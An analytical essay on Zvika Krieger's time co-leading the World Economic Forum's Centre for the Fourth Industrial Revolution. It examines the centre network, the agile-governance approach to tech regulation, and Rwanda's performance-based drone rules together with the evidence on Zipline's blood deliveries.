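# Zvika Krieger at the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution

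## Krieger's role and the Centre's beginnings

Zvika Krieger, a former journalist and US State Department official, helped lead the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco from about early 2017 until moving to Facebook around the start of 2020. The Centre worked on rules for new technologies, including drones, artificial intelligence, self-driving vehicles and blockchain (a shared digital ledger that no single party can alter). Its staff brought governments, companies and civil society groups together to draft the rules, tested them with one government or company, and offered the results to others.

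The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a Geneva-based organisation for public-private cooperation founded by Klaus Schwab, a German business theorist. It holds a yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland, as well as regional meetings, and publishes research on the world economy. Business leaders fund its activities, as an October 2016 essay in Fortune noted. This matters because the Forum later helped governments write rules for business.

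### Why the Forum opened an office in San Francisco

The Centre took its name from Schwab's account of economic history, in which steam power, electricity and computers each drove an industrial revolution and a fourth is now under way. Fortune's essay summed up the fourth as sensors and artificial intelligence. The World Economic Forum's *Navigating the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) defined it more broadly as the technologies that connect the physical, digital and biological worlds, including gene editing as well as drones. Schwab thought these technologies could raise incomes and improve lives around the world. Cheney's *Why the World Economic Forum launched a 'do tank'* (2017) quoted his warning that they could also increase inequality by disrupting labour markets.

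The idea is loose enough to cover almost any recent technology. But the case for the Centre rested less on Schwab's account of history than on a simpler claim about government. Murat Sönmez, a member of the Forum's managing board and a former executive at the software maker Tibco, told Reuters on 10 October 2016, the day the Forum announced the office, that many policies and regulations dated from before the internet and that "policy-makers don't know what to do." Fortune ran the interview as *World Economic Forum Launches San Francisco Tech Policy Center* (2016). In 2017 the Forum added that governments regulated some technologies heavily and others hardly at all, and that officials had nowhere to work alongside the people at the cutting edge. The Forum set up the office near technology companies to address these problems.

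The Forum also needed to improve its reputation. Fortune's essay described it as "better known for its talking", and Sönmez promised a "do tank" in place of a think tank. The San Francisco office would be the Forum's third outside Geneva, after New York and Beijing, and would occupy part of the Presidio, a converted army base near the Golden Gate Bridge. Sönmez told Reuters to expect 50 to 60 people and about ten projects by the end of 2017. About half the people would be full-time staff, and most of the rest would be fellows on loan from companies, universities and governments. The Centre therefore planned from the outset to rely on people with other main employers for much of its work, which makes it harder to tell who did what there.

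The Centre opened on 24 March 2017. By January 2018 its projects covered self-driving vehicles, artificial intelligence, blockchain, drones, precision medicine (treatment fitted to a patient's genes and circumstances) and the "internet of things" (everyday devices with network connections).

### Krieger's route to the Centre

Krieger worked in foreign affairs before moving into technology policy. A Stanford Law School biography written during Krieger's time at the Forum lists almost a decade in journalism, first as Newsweek's Middle East correspondent, based in Egypt and Lebanon, then as an editor and writer at The New Republic and foreign policy correspondent at The Atlantic. Krieger next helped relaunch the Center for Middle East Peace as its senior vice president, then joined the Defense Department as an adviser to Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter. Krieger went on to be a senior strategist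 in the defense secretary's office, working on issues from climate change to emerging technology. At the State Department, Krieger set up and led an innovation lab in Washington and, around the start of 2016, became the department's first representative to Silicon Valley. *What the State Department Can Learn from Silicon Valley* (Lashinsky, 2016) described Krieger as "a fan of design thinking", in which teams build rough versions of a product and revise them as users respond.

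The Silicon Valley post is the part of Krieger's career most relevant to the Centre. Krieger described the post in a 2016 Nextgov interview, *State Department's One-Man Mission to Scout Silicon Valley*. The idea came from Antony Blinken, then deputy secretary of state, who argued, in Krieger's retelling, that big technology companies affected foreign policy more than most of the countries where the United States kept a full embassy. Yet nobody at the department was responsible for dealing with these companies. In January 2018, by then speaking for the Forum, Krieger gave Fast Company much the same reason, saying that technology companies affected nearly every foreign-policy issue.

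The envoy had no office and, in Krieger's words, "zero budget", but could draw on the State Department's power to convene. Krieger would bring companies and aid organisations together to work on an issue such as refugees, test their ideas against the department's experience abroad, and then "get out of the way". In the examples from the interview, Airbnb looked at how its platform could support refugee resettlement, Google supplied laptops to refugee camps in Europe, and more than 1,000 refugees earned certificates through the online course provider Coursera. Krieger was also following blockchain, gene editing and artificial intelligence, and all three areas, broadly defined, were later part of the Centre's work.

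So the Forum hired someone who had already spent a year doing, on a smaller scale, what it wanted the Centre to do. Krieger's view of government and technology companies seems to have changed little afterwards. In TheBridge's *Zvika Krieger*, a profile that lists the Facebook job as current, Krieger again advised government to bring people together and then step aside. Krieger also warned that technology companies that ignored governments and charities for the sake of "disruption" would repeat mistakes those bodies had made ten years before.

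### Dates, titles and Murat Sönmez

None of these biographies gives the dates of Krieger's time at the Centre, so they have to be inferred from other dated material. In December 2016 Krieger was still at the State Department and talking about a permanent office there. The administration that had created the post left in January 2017 and the Centre opened in March, so Krieger likely started in early 2017, though the first firm date is that of the Fast Company interview a year later. Cunningham, in the podcast interview *How will the Lightning Fast Speed of Technology Innovation Strike Society?*, still introduced Krieger by a Centre title, on a page that mentions events of May 2019. The Forum's website also has an article of predictions for 2020 under Krieger's name. Krieger therefore left no earlier than the middle of 2019, and probably around the turn of the year, after close to three years.

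Sources describe Krieger's position differently. Cunningham gave his title as head of technology, policy and partnerships, while the Stanford biography and TheBridge both describe him as "co-leading" the Centre. The biography on the Forum's own site, *Zvika Krieger*, mentions a seat on the Forum's Executive Committee. Sönmez, however, was the Centre's head. The Forum had named Sönmez to lead it in October 2016, months before Krieger could have arrived, and All East Africa (2018) still quoted Sönmez under that title in January 2018. Most likely, Sönmez ran the Centre as a whole and answered for it to the Forum's managing board, while Krieger was in charge of the policy projects and of relations with the governments and companies that joined them. "Co-lead" is a fair description of that arrangement if it isn't taken to mean equal rank.

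### The network and the thirteen countries

In January 2018 the Forum announced that it would repeat the San Francisco model elsewhere. Sister centres in China, India and Japan followed that year. A second tier of affiliate centres grew alongside them, each run by a government or academic institution in the host country. The affiliates were to work with host governments and private companies and build on projects already under way in San Francisco, according to Workplace Insight (2018).

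The Israeli government, for example, decided by formal resolution in January 2019 to join as an affiliate. It housed its centre in a state agency, the Israel Innovation Authority, whose staff then looked for projects with the transport, health and justice ministries. The San Francisco centre supplied the model and the contacts.

Krieger's Forum biography makes a grander claim, that Krieger "launched Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 13 countries". This can be checked against a list of the network's members that the Israeli agency published in about 2019, near the end of Krieger's tenure. The table compares that list with the membership in the World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (June 2026).

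| Country | Israel Innovation Authority list, about 2019 | World Economic Forum list, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Main centre (San Francisco) | No centre |
| China | Main centre | No centre |
| Japan | Main centre | No centre |
| India | Main centre | National centre (2018), Telangana (2023), Andhra Pradesh (2026) |
| Israel | Affiliate | National centre (2019) |
| United Arab Emirates | Affiliate | National centre (2019), two in Abu Dhabi (2026) |
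| Saudi Arabia | Affiliate | National centre (2020), space (2024), cyber economics (2025) |
| Colombia | Affiliate | Medellín (2024) |
| South Africa | Affiliate | Pretoria (2025) |
| Brazil | Affiliate | No centre |
| Norway | Affiliate | No centre |

That makes eleven countries against the biography's thirteen. The Israeli agency may have left some out, since it introduced its affiliates with the word "including". Rwanda would be a twelfth if it had agreed to join before Krieger left, though the Forum dates its centre to 2020. Thirteen is believable as a count of countries that had signed up, but harder to accept as a count of working offices, because Saudi Arabia was already on the list in about 2019 and the Forum says the Saudi centre launched in 2020.

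I would put more weight on the verb than on the number.

The evidence supports saying only that Krieger "helped to launch" the centres, since "launched" suggests he did it alone. Each centre needed a host government or institution to decide on it and staff it. San Francisco, the first on the list, was Sönmez's project before Krieger joined. Another colleague, Sebastian Buckup, headed the affiliate network at some point, according to an undated biography on Coursera. Krieger may well have negotiated many of the agreements, as a head of partnerships would.

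Many of those early centres did not last. Five of the eleven countries have no centre in the 2026 list, including the United States, where the network began. Colombia and South Africa are on the list, but their centres opened years after Krieger left. Only India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates have a centre that the Forum dates to his tenure.

The network has nonetheless grown to 24 centres in 18 countries. The Forum announced five new ones in January 2026, and Onyeagoro (2026) described their plans in *World Economic Forum Expands Fourth Industrial Revolution Network with Five New Centres*. The centres in Paris, at Imperial College London and at Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence will work on artificial intelligence. A second Abu Dhabi centre will cover quantum technology, robotics and space, and one in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh will cover energy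 and cyber resilience. Membership still changes quickly. The World Economic Forum's *Three New Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Announced* (2025) listed two centres in the United States and one in Kazakhstan, but all three had dropped off the list by June 2026.

The purpose has also changed. Drafting rules was the main activity in Krieger's years and is now one of several. In 2017 the Forum wanted the Centre to develop and test recommendations for governing new technologies. Its present technology centre, the *Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation*, aims first to speed up their adoption, in a "safe and equitable manner". The 2026 report has the same emphasis, with case studies such as a laboratory training course in Telangana that led to 105 internships and job offers. Some centres still work on rules. Serbia's took a law on electronic sick leave through consultations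 with more than 500 people and organisations, and Rwanda's still describes its job as designing and testing policy frameworks.

### What carries Krieger's name

Krieger left a thin public record for someone who helped run an office of this size. It includes interviews, chiefly those with Fast Company and Cunningham, and occasional remarks to the press. Krieger's author page at the World Economic Forum also lists the Forum's article *9 reasons to be optimistic about tech in 2020*. Eight colleagues wrote and signed its nine predictions, on subjects from rare diseases to digital trade, so Krieger wrote at most a short introduction. The opinions on chatbots and blockchain in the article are those of the colleagues.

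The Centre's projects require the same care in attribution. Krieger is responsible for what Krieger wrote or said. A document Krieger signed with others is evidence that Krieger agreed with it and wrote, at most, part of it. Responsibility for everything else belongs to the Centre, the colleagues and fellows who signed it, or the government that put it into force. When Rwanda announced new drone rules in January 2018, a Rwandan minister spoke of a framework "developed in consultation with" the Centre, and Sönmez praised the country as a possible model for others. In Face2Face Africa, Krieger explained how the project had started: "They came to us".

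## How agile governance was meant to work

The Centre's staff thought technology was changing faster than law could follow. In *How governance is changing in the 4IR*, Elmi and Davis (2018) repeated a remark by Madeleine Albright, the former US secretary of state, that governments face 21st-century problems with 20th-century mindsets and 19th-century institutions. Elmi, who headed government affairs at the Centre, and Davis wanted governments to respond sooner to new technologies. They also thought some criticism of governments was unfair, since governments serve whole populations and find it far harder to coordinate than any company does.

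The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), a guide for regulators, identifies three problems. Rules can fall behind new products, an innovation can fall under several regulators, and officials can struggle to decide who should be held responsible for a risk. Faster rule-making would help mainly with the first.

The guide's figures are weaker than its reasoning. Deloitte found that 67% of the current sections of the US Code of Federal Regulations had never been edited, but an old rule may still work. In a British survey, 92% of businesses expected to lose revenue if regulators failed to keep pace with disruptive change over the next two to three years. That is evidence of businesses' worries, and the public might have different ones.

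Regulators who act early also risk writing rules for a technology that nobody yet understands, though they may miss a danger if they wait. The Forum proposed starting with guidance and voluntary standards, which officials can revise easily, and writing them into law once the technology has matured.

### An idea from software

The word "agile" comes from programmers, who have used it since a 2001 manifesto to describe releasing software in short cycles and improving each version from users' experience. In 2015 a Forum council on software and society proposed that governments work the same way. Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie list the four principles of this approach in *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*. Governments should care more about outcomes than rules, respond to change even if that means departing from the plan, prefer participation to control, and let people organise themselves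 where they can.

The World Economic Forum's formal definition comes from its 2018 white paper *Agile Governance*, which called for "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" in which governments no longer act alone. The Forum's page for the paper lists no authors, and there is no evidence that Krieger wrote any of it. A longer version of the definition, which Mergenthaler and colleagues quote, adds that agile governance should contribute to "actual or perceived end-user value". The phrase suits a software customer better than a citizen, who has to obey a rule whether or not it is useful.

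The definition combines two proposals, which are to revise rules often on the basis of trials and to share the drafting with companies and civil society. A government could run trials without involving companies, or negotiate a rule with industry and then leave it unchanged for thirty years. Evidence that trials improve rules therefore doesn't show that companies should help draft them.

Urenio Watch's *Agile Governance Reimagining Policy-making in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018) summarises the white paper's main methods, which include systems thinking (tracing how a rule in one area affects others) and design thinking, which Krieger already favoured at the State Department. The white paper also recommended policy labs and regulatory sandboxes. A policy lab is a small team, usually inside government, that tries out new ways of making policy. Denmark set up one of the first, MindLab,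 in 2002. A sandbox lets companies try a product under relaxed or special rules while the regulator watches. Elmi and Davis gave the example of Sweden's policy for testing self-driving vehicles in Gothenburg.

Broekaert and Espinel (2018), who supported the idea, went further in *How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?* They suggested that industries could regulate themselves through private standards bodies, with governments as "super-regulators" that authorise those bodies and judge their results. A super-regulator would do much less than a sandbox regulator, who still decides what each company may do. They also favoured performance-based regulation, which the Centre had helped Rwanda to adopt for drones.

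### The four phases of a project

In a brochure of December 2018 the Centre divided its projects into four phases: scoping, framework development, trial and revision, and scaling up.

Scoping means choosing a problem and finding the people to work on it. Krieger says that in Rwanda the government brought the problem to the Centre. A project can go wrong at this stage if its organisers consult only established companies, described in the Forum's guide as the "usual suspects", or if nobody checks whether a new rule is necessary. According to the guide, existing regulations often allow more than businesses realise. In such cases a company needs advice, which is much cheaper than a trial.

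During framework development, the Centre's staff worked with fellows from governments and companies to turn the problem into a draft. The results ranged from regulations to toolkits for company boards. A draft may favour whoever helped to write it. A group with very different interests may also settle on wording so general that everyone can sign it without changing anything.

In the trial phase, a government or company uses the draft and the drafters revise it. The Forum's guide explains how a regulator should run a trial of a new product, and much of its advice also applies to trying out a rule. The regulator publishes criteria, invites applications, and agrees a written protocol with each company it accepts, including safeguards for the public. The regulator gives the company a temporary licence or promises not to take enforcement action, and the company shares its data in return. At the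 end, the regulator evaluates the trial and decides whether to change the rules for everyone. If the regulator has no plan for that last step, the companies in the trial may keep a private advantage.

San Francisco's trial of shared electric scooters is an example of this process. The city's transport agency reviewed 12 applications and gave permits to two companies, with a cap of 625 scooters for the first six months and 2,500 later. It published its reasons and used what it learned to write new permit conditions on parking, complaints and work with local communities. It then gave permits to four companies. The guide reports 6,700 rides a day after the trial, which shows that people liked the scooters, but injuries and blocked pavements would be a better test of the rules.

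Scaling up means persuading other governments and companies to adopt the result. The Forum had reason to want this, since its white paper *Global Technology Governance* described a serious lack of rules that work across borders and "relatively few 'leading practices'" to copy.

This is also the phase in which success is hardest to measure. The World Economic Forum's *More than 20 Governance Protocols Created or Piloted to Accelerate Impact* (2020) gives the count in its text as "almost 20" since March 2017, slightly fewer than in its title. The phrase "created or piloted" is a more serious problem, because it gives equal weight to a document that the network has only published, such as the draft child-protection guidelines of September 2019, and a rule that a government has tried.

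### Fellows and councils

The Centre relied on borrowed fellows to carry projects through these phases. RCR Wireless reported that members of the network would send staff to join project teams in San Francisco for 12 to 18 months. The members included five G7 countries, other governments such as those of Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and three international bodies, among them UNICEF and the World Food Programme.

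The arrangement was practical because a civil servant who had spent a year on a draft could take it home, explain it to colleagues and point out where it conflicted with national law. But fellows also returned to their employers. This was mostly harmless for a government's fellow, since the government would have to live with the rule, but a company's fellow might have a conflict of interest if the rules covered the company's own products.

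The Forum's global councils, groups of experts it invites to work on one subject, helped develop agile governance as outside advisers before and after the white paper. The council on software and society wrote the 2015 principles. A later council on agile governance, co-chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and Lisa Witter of the government-learning company Apolitical, worked on a toolkit for policymakers.

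### What Krieger said about it

Krieger discussed agile governance on a podcast more than a year after moving to Facebook, while serving as its director of responsible innovation. Digital Mindfulness' *#147 Emerging Tech & Responsible Innovation with Zvika Krieger* (2021) is a 38-minute episode released on 5 April. The episode notes list three "insights": the rise of agile governance and its importance to innovation, the innovation coming from emerging countries, and the idea that digital transformation depends on governance as much as on technical foresight. They also list two British government initiatives, the Better Regulation Executive and a fund for regulators' experiments. The notes are the podcast's own summaries, so they show what the conversation covered but not how Krieger argued for any of it.

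The evidence from Stanford is even weaker. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Prototyping for Policy* (2018) announced the lab's summit on using design methods to make policy, held on 9 and 10 November 2018. The event's site has a biography of Krieger, who was then at the Centre, but no record of a talk by him. The biography does show a long interest in the subject, as he had taught courses on technology, design and policy at Stanford, Berkeley and the Rhode Island School of Design.

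The organisers' views were close to the Centre's. Hagan wrote in *How to bring a spirit of prototyping into the policymaking process* that the aim was to run more experiments and involve more people in making policy. On the event's site, Stanford Law School described a prototype as a cheap sketch of how a policy might work, useful even if it fails because the failure can point to a better pilot. This is a more modest claim than the Forum's, because it means a trial can be valuable for what the drafters learn, whether or not another country wants the result.

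### Who gets to write the rules

Harris Gleckman, a former United Nations official and prominent critic of multistakeholder governance, objects that it moves decisions from governments, which answer to citizens, to groups whose members the organiser has chosen. If he is right, better trials would not solve this problem, because the wrong people would still be drafting the rules.

Agile governance gives critics a good example of business influence, because an industry's chief lobbyist had a leading part in developing this theory of how governments should regulate industry. Victoria Espinel chaired the council that wrote the 2015 principles while running BSA, a trade association for software companies. Three years later she co-wrote the article that recommended self-regulation and "super-regulators". She did this openly, under her own title, and software companies do have relevant knowledge.

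The Forum defends its approach in its guide by arguing that companies know more than regulators about new products and are therefore usually better placed to manage the risks. That is a good reason to consult companies but a poor one for letting them draft rules, because an official who knows less than a company will also find it harder to notice when a draft suits the company too well.

The guide takes "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, more seriously than the early articles did. It also acknowledges that direct talks between a regulator and a business can leave citizens out. It recommends opening trials to every business that meets published criteria, limiting how long the special treatment lasts, assigning enforcement to separate staff and publishing the lessons. These protections are sensible for a regulator's own trials, but they don't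 cover the earlier stage, when the Forum decides whom to invite.

Invitations matter because small organisations can rarely spare the staff. A company can lend an employee to San Francisco for a year much more easily than a tenants' group can. Devex's *Why WEF is working with NGOs on the fourth industrial revolution* reported the same difficulty at a separate Forum platform for civil society, which had to work out how to involve smaller groups as well as large international charities.

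People close to the Forum accept much of the point about accountability. Schaake and Witter wrote in *How leaders can use 'agile governance' to drive tech and win trust* that governments answer to society at large, while the other participants answer to only part of it. They added that some companies had misused sandboxes as marketing tools. Mergenthaler and colleagues, who worked for the Forum, said that technology companies "do not have a political mandate".

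Schaake and Witter still thought the method worthwhile "as long as the role of government is respected". This is the best reply to Gleckman. The Centre could only propose rules, and a government had to enact them and be accountable for them. For example, Rwanda's civil aviation authority set the acceptable levels of risk for drones.

The reply is convincing for laws and regulations, but less so for the guidance, codes of conduct and voluntary standards that agile governance also favours, because these can shape an industry without a minister or parliament approving them. The Forum's guide acknowledges that such documents often go through less rigorous checks than regulation and can unfairly favour certain companies. Rules that are easier to revise tend to get less scrutiny, which is a drawback of the agile approach.

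### Whether a pilot works elsewhere

Even if a pilot succeeds and every interest is fairly represented, its results may not carry over to another country. The first country may have volunteered because its ministers were already keen. Its regulator will have given a handful of companies far more attention than it could give a whole industry, since trials are "highly resource-intensive", according to the guide.

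Performance-based rules are especially hard to transfer from one country to another. A regulator has to judge whether each company's method is safe enough, and the guide warns that regulators may struggle with this and companies may lack the skill or motive to comply. A country with few inspectors might do better with a plain list of required equipment, even if the list becomes outdated quickly. According to the guide, detailed rules are preferable where conditions are stable and every company needs to take the same steps.

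In one of the Forum's favourite examples, Japan exempts self-driving cars on trial from some ordinary requirements, agrees voluntary technical standards with industry and revises them using data from the trials. In an article on agile regulation, the World Economic Forum (2021) said the approach had helped companies such as Honda adapt their vehicles to Japan's distinct traffic, regulations and laws. Cars and testing rules that suit Japan may not suit other countries.

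A supporter could answer that the second country should treat the first country's rule as a draft, then test and revise it. This fits the theory and would still save some work. But each new country would need its own trial, with its own staff and evaluation, so scaling up would be slower and more expensive than passing on a finished rule.

### After Krieger left

As the idea became popular, some people misunderstood it. In an article that the World Economic Forum (2019) published during Krieger's last year there, the authors complained that people believed sandboxes have no rules and that "agile governance means fast and cheap". The 2020 guide does not call trials "sandboxes", because some countries use that word for services that only give companies advice.

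The guide was the Forum's fullest attempt to turn the white paper into practical instructions. It covers seven approaches, from scanning for new technologies to cooperating across borders, and includes methods the Centre had not adopted, such as publishing rules as computer code. It reports that advice services for innovators existed in more than 50 jurisdictions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its own recommendation on agile regulation in 2021. More recently, the World Economic Forum (2025) and the United Arab Emirates' cabinet secretariat launched the Global Regulatory Innovation Platform to promote the approach internationally.

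Agile governance methods have been adopted well before being shown to work. The Forum wrote in 2020 that its guide was "not a good-practice guide", because in many cases there was too little evidence to recommend the methods firmly. It found a "paucity of evidence" on regulatory experiments in particular, which it blamed on their novelty and on regulators who had not evaluated them properly.

Most of the guide's examples describe activities without testing whether they improved rules. A competition run by the solicitors' regulator for England and Wales attracted more than 100 entries for services to help people with legal problems, and supported eight finalists. New Zealand's example comes closer to a test. Officials there drafted two trial pieces of regulation in English and in software code at the same time, and found that this made the logic of the rules clearer, but they were judging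 their own drafts. A stronger test would compare rules made this way with rules made in the ordinary way, and check after a few years which had prevented more harm and at what cost.

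## Drone rules in Rwanda

Rwanda is hilly, and a drive to fetch blood for a patient could take hours. Zipline, a drone company from California, began flying blood to rural hospitals there in October 2016, five months before the Centre opened in San Francisco. In 2017 the Rwandan government and the Centre started work on new drone rules, and the project became the Centre's best-documented pilot.

### How Zipline got permission to fly

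Rwanda was writing drone rules before the Centre existed. In 2015, when Norman Foster's architecture firm and its partners proposed building drone ports in the country, the civil aviation authority was already drafting regulations for the cabinet, according to Hiiraan Online's *Rwanda to host world's first drone airport*. The World Economic Forum's *Advanced Drone Operations Toolkit* (2018), a guide for aviation regulators, describes the first rules as "quite prescriptive". They suited small camera drones that stayed within the pilot's sight. New applicants had to wait 20 days, and at first only Zipline and a Rwandan company, Charis, got access to the airspace.

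Zipline's drones fly themselves far out of sight, and nobody on the ground can take over the controls. The government bypassed its own rules by authorising them as state aircraft, for emergency deliveries only. The aviation authority still wanted proof that they were safe. Its inspectors visited the site and reviewed flight data and training. Zipline then flew a 10-kilometre route with observers watching, to show that a drone would keep to its planned path and altitude. In a second demonstration, it showed that a drone could circle for an hour and still deliver usable blood. The company also argued that Rwanda had too little air traffic for collisions to be a serious risk, even if the drones could not detect other aircraft.

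Will Hetzler, Zipline's chief operating officer, said the process took about 18 months from concept to first flights, including a year with the aviation authority. President Paul Kagame launched the service on 14 October 2016, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), an opinion article. The service began with 21 district hospitals. CIO Africa's *Rwanda takes the lead in adopting performance-based drone regulation* reported that Zipline had made over 3,000 deliveries by January 2018. By January 2019 it had flown more than 10,000 times, according to Jackson and Hance's *How Delivery Drones Are Saving Lives in Rwanda* (2019).

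### Rwanda's request and the Davos announcement

*Rwanda flaunts drone technology advancement at World Economic Forum 2018* (Boakye, 2018) quoted the rest of Krieger's account of how the project began. He said the Rwandans wanted to be "the world's leader on this technology" and asked for "the most enabling, well-designed policy". His account was published in the week of the announcement, when both partners had reason to stress Rwanda's ambition. But it fits the comments of Rwanda's technology minister, Jean de Dieu Rurangirwa, who told the press that the government wanted to build on Zipline's success and "nurture a drone industry".

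A task force met weekly during 2017 to draft the rules. Its members came from the aviation authority, the technology ministry and the Centre's drone team, which Timothy Reuter headed and Harrison Wolf helped to lead. The Rwandan government also had a fellow at the Forum, Alline Kabbatende. There is no evidence that Krieger drafted any of the rules. The cabinet approved them in January 2018, and Rwanda presented them at Davos on 23 January, the first day of the Forum's annual meeting, as All East Africa reported.

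The Forum's accounts of its role have varied. In the toolkit, it wrote that the Rwandan authority had developed the regulation with the Centre's support. In *Revamping drone regulations for innovation and safety*, it wrote that it had "teamed up" with Rwanda to draft "the world's first framework for governing drones at scale". The first account is closer to the minister's, and I trust it more.

The authority seems to have consulted outsiders late. After the announcement, it called a meeting of 15 organisations to discuss the new rules: four international drone operators, two Rwandan companies, four academic institutions and five government ministries. The Forum described the meeting as partly a way to collect public feedback, but none of them represented patients or people living under the flight paths. Zipline and the government had at least spoken to local communities about the blood service,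 to show them that the drones were not filming.

### Approving a flight instead of an aircraft

Aviation regulators usually certify an aircraft before it can fly, which requires the manufacturer to show that the design meets detailed technical standards. This works well for airliners, which change slowly, but drones change quickly and often have no agreed standards. By the time Amazon got clearance for one drone, it was already several versions ahead, according to the World Economic Forum's *What the world can learn from Rwanda's approach to drones*. Many countries also imposed blanket limits, such as requiring pilots to keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time.

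Under performance-based regulation, the government sets the level of safety a flight must reach, and the operator proposes how to reach it. The regulator approves a particular mission after considering the people who will run it, the system they will use, the environment and the purpose of the flight. Some aircraft will still need certification.

Suppose a company wants to carry vaccines from a depot to a clinic 40 kilometres away, over farmland and past a small town, with one person supervising several drones. A rule that pilots must see their drones would end the application at once. A regulator using the performance-based approach would look at all four elements:

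- **Personnel:** Can the supervisor handle several drones if two have problems at once? The regulator might require special training, a second pilot or a lower limit on the number of drones.
- **Environment:** Who is on the ground, and what else is in the air? The company might have to route its drones around the town and agree altitudes with air traffic control.
- **Mission:** What is the drone carrying, how often will it fly, and how will it deliver the package? A regulator might accept more risk for urgent vaccines than for takeaway food, and might ask for a fenced drop zone at the clinic.
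- **System:** What happens if the battery fades or the radio link fails? The regulator might ask for backup parts, a protected radio frequency, a parachute or records showing how often the drone has failed.

The regulator then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, perhaps after a few test flights. The main attraction of this approach is that another company could win approval for the same route by a different method, such as fitting sensors that detect other aircraft instead of relying on air traffic control. A company can also offset a weakness in one element with strength in another, so a drone with a short safety record might be acceptable over empty fields but not over a market.

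Regulators often use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to make these decisions. It draws on the "bow-tie" model, a diagram with the possible causes of an accident on one side and the possible harms on the other. The regulator examines the barriers on each side, such as a backup battery or a parachute, and judges how reliable they are.

All this takes a lot of staff time. In 2018 Zipline planned to grow from 21 sites to 473, and Hetzler expected the route reviews to take five years. Switzerland, a much richer country, stopped all drone approvals in October 2017 because its regulator lacked the resources.

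### The toolkit that Krieger signed

The Forum tried to spread the approach through the Drone Innovators Network, a group in which aviation authorities share research and policies. It launched the network in Zurich on 26 June 2018, as its *Drones for Humanity* (2018) announced. The toolkit followed in December, with case studies of Rwanda and Switzerland and advice from 12 aviation authorities. Besides performance-based rules, it recommends councils that bring ministries together, early talks with the police and the public, and places to test drones, such as a flight corridor that UNICEF and the Malawian authorities had opened near Lilongwe.

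Krieger signed the preface with Wolf and Reuter. They argued that many new technologies spread without suitable rules, but drones are already subject to aviation rules, and governments' "inability to update legacy rules" prevents useful flights. Government inaction therefore keeps drones grounded, though it wouldn't stop people from using a new app.

In this case, then, agile governance meant permitting more. The three wanted regulators to adopt models that "accelerate the promise of drones for all".

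They were right that old rules were a barrier. As late as September 2019, some African countries barred most civilian drone use, according to the World Economic Forum's *Drone challenge brings together technology leaders and African regulators* (2019). Rwanda supports the point less clearly, because Zipline had the president's support and flew under a special arrangement. The old rules were probably a bigger obstacle for small companies, which couldn't expect the same treatment.

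The preface is also too optimistic about safety. It calls for transport systems to meet society's demands "without adding additional risks", but more flights will usually mean more risk to somebody. The toolkit's main text sets a more realistic standard of reducing risk to "an acceptable level". That leaves open who decides what is acceptable, and the people under a flight path may not be the ones who benefit from the flights.

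### What the drones did for hospitals

Two studies give good evidence that the blood deliveries worked. Nisingizwe and colleagues published one in The Lancet Global Health in 2022, using records from 20 Rwandan health facilities for 2015 to 2019. Drones delivered 12,733 blood orders, 43% of them emergencies, between March 2017 and December 2019. The average delivery took 49.6 minutes, including preparation. A driver took a median of 120 minutes to bring blood back by road, according to a later review, *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*.

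On average, drones were 79 minutes faster than the blood service's estimated driving times and 98 minutes faster than Google Maps estimates. The time saved ranged from 3 to 211 minutes, depending on distance and road quality. These figures are approximate because the researchers compared real drone flights with estimated drives.

They studied waste differently, by checking whether the monthly number of expired blood units departed from its earlier trend after drone deliveries began. It fell by 7.1 units a month (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.8), a 67% reduction after a year. With this design, the result could also reflect other changes to the blood supply made at about the same time.

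*Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2026 review, pointed out that faster delivery is only useful if it changes what happens to patients or supplies. In *Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare*, Jeon, Lucarelli, Mazarati and colleagues tested whether it does. Hospitals joined the drone service at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at hospitals that had joined with changes at others over the same period. This helps rule out national improvements in health care as the cause of any difference.

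Deaths in hospital from severe bleeding after childbirth fell by 51%, and deaths among trauma patients by 30%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda Is Using Drones to Improve Health Care*. Hospitals also kept 63% less red blood in stock and wasted 40% less. Survival improved mainly at hospitals near the drone ports, which also gave more transfusions, especially of platelets and plasma that Rwandan hospitals cannot store. More distant hospitals still saved blood.

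Drones also can't make up for the lack of a doctor. Michigan Public's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026) described a pregnant woman who took three hours to reach a doctor in April 2026. Two drones then delivered blood for her within minutes, and she and her baby survived.

### Whether the new rules deserve credit

These results are evidence that the drones worked, but the Centre contributed to the rules. The preface conflates the two when it describes Rwandan clinics, "bolstered by performance-based regulations", receiving medical deliveries. Zipline had been making those deliveries for 15 months before the rules existed. According to the Forum's own case study, Zipline's success persuaded the government to rewrite the rules.

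The toolkit also makes the stronger claim that the new rules "led directly to an increase in operations". Its best example is Charis, which mapped more than 20,000 hectares in over 1,200 flights between January and early November 2018. The Forum gave no 2017 figure for comparison. Charis had been adding services such as crop surveys and mine inspections and was now working in three countries, so it might have grown without the new rules. Its founder, Eric Rutayisire, said the rules had made the company put safety measures in place and improve its skills, which is a believable benefit but a different one from an increase in operations.

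I would give the new rules little credit for Zipline's growth in 2018. If each flight was a delivery, Zipline flew almost three times as often that year as it had before the rules. But in April 2018 it introduced a faster drone, and it also cut the time between an order and a launch from ten minutes to one. The Forum itself reported that the new rules had "temporarily slowed" Zipline's work.

A fair test would compare applications, approvals, waiting times and accidents before and after January 2018, both in Rwanda and in a similar country that kept its old rules. Zipline and the Rwandan authorities recorded incidents, according to the toolkit, but the Forum published no totals, so a reader can't tell whether the extra freedom led to more accidents.

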